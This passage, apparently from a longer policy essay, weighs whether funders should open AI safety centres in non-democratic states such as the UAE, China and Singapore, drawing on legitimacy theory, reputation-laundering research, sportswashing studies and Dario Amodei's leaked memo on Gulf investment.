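Philosophers developed ideas about legitimacy for institutions that govern people, which a research centre does not do. A British charity, for example, does not ask Dutch voters for consent before it opens an office in Amsterdam. Consent matters more once a centre approves products, spends public money or tests systems on residents' data.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the legitimacy of AI governance on a scale from strong to failing. A strong arrangement rests on a deliberative legislative process and on reasons that people with different worldviews could accept. A strained one has a contested democratic basis, delegates to non-democratic actors or makes its reasons inaccessible. A failing one exercises quasi-governmental authority without democratic authorisation. By these definitions, Singapore's institute is probably strained, because people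 dispute how democratic the country is. The American centre is strained too, because it has stopped publishing its test reports. An Emirati state laboratory that certifies products would fail. A nearby foreign-funded group that only published research would exercise no such authority, so the objection that the public had not consented to it would be much weaker.

Without free elections, it is hard to establish whether people in Abu Dhabi or Shanghai consent to their government. Nearly nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners who chose to come, which resembles Locke's tacit consent, but many arrived in debt to recruiters and need an employer to keep their visas. In China, surveys routinely find that over 90% of people support the Communist Party. Erin Baggott Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found similar support when they asked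 directly. When they used a list experiment, in which people report how many statements they agree with but not which ones, support fell to between 50% and 70%. That is still a majority, but the researchers treat it as an upper bound.

Judged by results, Singapore does well, with high incomes, long lives and good public housing. China's government has overseen an enormous fall in poverty. The Emirati government provides well for its citizens but much less well for the migrant workers who build its data centres.

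Approval in a funder's home country does not make an AI institute legitimate in its host country. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that each political community produces legitimacy through its own institutions, so no single global design can win recognition everywhere. It recommends setting rules in venues that people already regard as authoritative, explaining them in locally credible ways, and giving people a real chance to challenge decisions. Singapore could follow all three recommendations for an AI institute. In the UAE and China, the third would be the hardest to follow, because complaints about a state-backed institute would go to courts that answer to the rulers.

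### The case against going

The philosopher Thomas Pogge has argued that when foreigners treat whoever holds power as entitled to sell a country's resources, they reward people for seizing and keeping power. Even with good intentions, a safety centre that accepted land, electricity or salaries from an unelected government would be taking things that belong to people who never agreed to give them.

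The centre might also make repression more effective. In The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, says the UAE is "at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance". The article also cites a former G42 engineer's claim that AI analysed every voice, video and text chat on ToTok for activity the government considered suspicious. Safety specialists know how to find a system's errors and make it follow instructions, and a security service would value both skills.

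Foreign scientists have unintentionally helped in this way. Kenneth Kidd, a Yale geneticist, shared DNA samples with researchers from China's Ministry of Public Security. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that ministry scientists had used them for comparison in work to distinguish Uyghurs from other groups, while the authorities were collecting DNA from Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Kidd said he had believed his partners followed the usual rules on consent.

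The same worry applies to home governments. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* warns that the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic could lead to the domestic surveillance and autonomous killing that safety researchers have long feared. An American institute therefore needs rules on who may use its methods as much as an Emirati one does, although Americans are better able to find out when someone breaks them.

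### Does the host's reputation improve?

Critics also expect a government to use a respected foreign partner to improve its own reputation. Prelec (2022), in *The Magic Wand of Reputation Laundering*, describes how kleptocrats, people who grew rich through corrupt power, distance themselves from the source of their money and recast themselves as "engaged global citizens". Cooley, Prelec and Heathershaw (2022), in *Foreign Donations in the Higher Education Sector*, identify four ways they do this through universities: gifts for academic programmes, naming rights, honorary degrees and board seats, and favourable admissions decisions. After surveying British university fundraisers, Cooley and his colleagues concluded that checks on donors, which usually cover only whether a gift is legal, often fail to stop the practice.

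Large donations give universities a reason to be lenient with donors. Donations to British and Irish universities nearly tripled in the decade to 2019, to £1.3 billion a year, according to the University of Exeter, and a fairly small number of wealthy people gave almost 80% of the money. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Waking Up to Reputation Laundering as a Mechanism for Transnational Kleptocracy* (2022) adds that respectability gained in Paris or Lisbon gives authoritarians resources they can use to strengthen their control at home. This research shows that the routes for laundering reputations are open and poorly guarded, but it provides much less evidence on whether anyone's opinion of the donors changed.

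Studies of sport have measured public opinion directly. The term "sportswashing", meaning a state's use of international sport to clean up its image, dates from 2015, according to *How Qatar Became a World Leader in Sportswashing*. *What do dictatorships get from hosting sports events?* introduces a study by Christian Gläßel and two colleagues, who surveyed over 2,000 Germans around the opening ceremony of the 2022 football World Cup in Qatar. The tournament did not improve Qatar's image, but it did raise sympathy for the Arab world, according to PoliSciData's summary, *Qatar World Cup Didn't Boost Qatar's Image*. German coverage had been unusually hostile, so the finding may not hold in countries where coverage was less hostile.

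*How the 2022 FIFA World Cup affected attitudes about Qatar* (Gerschewski, Giebler and colleagues, 2024) reports a pre-tournament experiment with more than 14,000 people in eight European countries. Descriptions that stressed human rights made people think worse of Qatar, while those that stressed its organisational ability made them think better of it. So a host's image can improve if the audience hears mainly about its competence.

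That should worry anyone planning a safety centre more than the German survey reassures them. A World Cup brings thousands of journalists, many of whom write about migrant workers. An AI institute would attract a few trade reporters and some officials, who would talk about its technical competence. Its audience would probably be ministers, investors and AI researchers, a small and influential group whose good opinion helps a government get chips and partners.

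Some of this is already happening with investments. Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports a statement by Abu Dhabi's MGX that one of the funding rounds it joined would support Anthropic's research on safety and interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers. A commentary in the same newspaper, *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence*, says the region "helped write the early chapters" of AI. Neither text mentions political prisoners. They show what a host would do with a safety centre, but they are not evidence that foreigners would be persuaded.

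### Does everyone gain from safer AI?

Defenders of the hedge reply that a catastrophe would not be confined to democracies. If a centre in Abu Dhabi helps prevent an engineered pandemic, it protects jailed dissidents there as well as ministers, and nobody can be excluded from the benefit. Covid-19 spread from one Chinese city to nearly every country within months, so the premise is sound for biological risks. It is plausible for AI agents that escape control.

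The argument applies to less safety research than it seems to. Research that keeps a model from helping a terrorist benefits everyone, but research that makes a model reliably obey its operator benefits whoever the operator is. The benefit also depends on the centre making a difference, which happened in only about 12% of cases in the earlier invented example, when home capacity failed and the non-democratic backup survived. The host government, however, would gain prestige as soon as the centre opened.

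Defenders also point out that leaving people out has drawbacks of its own. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls for a coalition of democracies to build AI infrastructure so that the technology develops "on democratic terms". By V-Dem's count, about 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. Most of them would have no voice in such a coalition, although its decisions would affect them. Existing bodies also leave many countries out. In 2024 a United Nations advisory group found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, and that only the G7 members belonged to all seven.

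A centre in the Gulf would do little for the countries excluded from AI governance. Most of them are poor, whereas the UAE and Singapore already sign declarations and host summits. Including the Emirati government also doesn't give its residents a say. The exclusion argument works better for Singapore, which also speaks for other small states and wrote an AI policy guide for them with Rwanda in 2024. A funder concerned mainly with exclusion would put money into Nairobi or Jakarta first.

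### Does engagement help reformers?

Foreign partnerships have a mixed record of strengthening reformers. The London School of Economics gave a doctorate in 2008 to Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the Libyan dictator's son, whom many Western officials regarded as a reformer, and then accepted a £1.5 million pledge from his foundation. In February 2011 Saif al-Islam threatened protesters with civil war on television, and the school's director resigned within two weeks.

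Major sporting events tend to worsen human rights in host countries, according to Gläßel and his colleagues. Their study of the 1978 World Cup in Argentina shows that foreign visitors changed the timing of repression without reducing it. The military government cleared the streets before the tournament, largely held back while foreign journalists were there, and returned to violence afterwards in the places where the journalists had stayed.

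Other cases are more encouraging. *Democracy and Foreign Education* (Spilimbergo, 2009) found that students who went abroad seemed to promote democracy in their home countries, but only if they had studied in democracies. This favours bringing Emirati or Chinese researchers to London over sending British ones to Abu Dhabi. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site. American scientists lived in Kazakhstan to run them and helped show that a test ban could be monitored on the ground.

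That is the closest precedent for placing safety staff in a rival state, and it did some good. But Mikhail Gorbachev was already in power and wanted a test ban, so engagement strengthened a reformer who could act. Nothing in the UAE or China today is obviously comparable. A funder should therefore treat help to reformers as a possible bonus and leave it out of the justification.

### Amodei's memo

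In July 2025 *Wired* published a leaked message in which Dario Amodei explained to Anthropic's staff why the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Anthropic had at first ruled out money from the region on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Amodei had written in 2024 that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

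Amodei defended taking Middle Eastern investment by its likely results. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He conceded that the money would enrich dictators, which he called "a real downside", but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also admitted that investors would gain some soft power over the company. As a safeguard, he would accept purely financial investment but still oppose large AI data centres in the Gulf, which he thought would put a dangerous supply chain in authoritarian hands.

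Critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, a charge Amodei had predicted and dismissed as a "Comms Headache". Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the memo with the company's safety-first image. Tokson told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi's stake suggests Anthropic's case against authoritarianism is "a cynical policy position", although he generally supports its call for chip controls on China. The Intercept also noted that an Anthropic policy paper from May 2026 condemned Chinese surveillance but did not mention the company's Emirati investor. The omission might be an effect of soft power, or it might only reflect Washington's preoccupation with China.

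Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that Qatar's fund became a "significant" investor within weeks. MGX co-led the February 2026 round, joined a $65 billion one in May and bought more shares when Anthropic listed that November. By then its paper gain was about $20 billion, so Amodei was right that the money would enrich the rulers. His claim that the money was necessary looks weaker for the later rounds, which drew dozens of other investors, than for 2025.

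The investors did not gain formal control of Anthropic. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters and a separate trust elects most of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a gain of $20 billion implies that MGX held at least 1.3% of the company. The Intercept had guessed that the stake was small.

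Placing staff in a government's country creates different risks for an organisation than taking that government's money. An investor can threaten to skip the next round, but the company's people and computers stay under American law. A centre in Abu Dhabi would depend on the host for visas, premises and its employees' physical safety, and no share structure protects against that. But the host would not make billions from the centre, and the research could be free to everyone. The memo's reasoning would probably permit a small group there working on open models, but rule out one that held closed models' weights or taught local staff how to get the most out of them.

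### When each ground permits the hedge

Someone who judges legitimacy by consent could accept a centre that has no public power in the host country, including any power to certify or license. The centre would use residents' data only with their free agreement, publish its contract with the host, and let residents take complaints to a panel that the host does not appoint. A government institute in Abu Dhabi or Shanghai could not meet this standard, however good its work. Singapore's institute could come close if Parliament voted on its mandate and opposition members could question its director.

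Joint tests with Chinese state laboratories, such as an exercise on runaway AI agents, are a special case because they could be justified on the same grounds as nuclear arms treaties with the Soviet Union. Democracies signed those treaties without endorsing how the Soviet Union treated its citizens, because the agreements limited a danger and gave neither side new authority over anyone. A jointly run institute in Shanghai would need further justification.

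Someone defending such a centre by its results has to show that the work reduces a danger the host's residents also face, and that it does more good there than the same money would in Seoul or Tokyo. The centre would have to refuse work for the police and security services, and publish in Arabic or Chinese as well as English. To limit the prestige it gives the government, it could keep officials off its board and rulers' names off its building. *Reputation Laundering in the University Sector of Open Societies*, by Cooley, Prelec and colleagues, recommends that universities provide ethics training across the institution, hold regular accountability reviews and give students a say in major endowment decisions. This is a partial model for a safety centre, which could give its staff a similar say over money from the host.

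The centre would also need to write a rule for leaving before it opens, because its managers will find reasons to stay once they have leases and colleagues there. The triggers might be the arrest of a researcher for publishing or a demand for data about residents, and an outside board could decide whether one has occurred. The funder would have to keep enough money abroad to move everyone who wants to go, including local staff, who have the most to fear if the centre closes.
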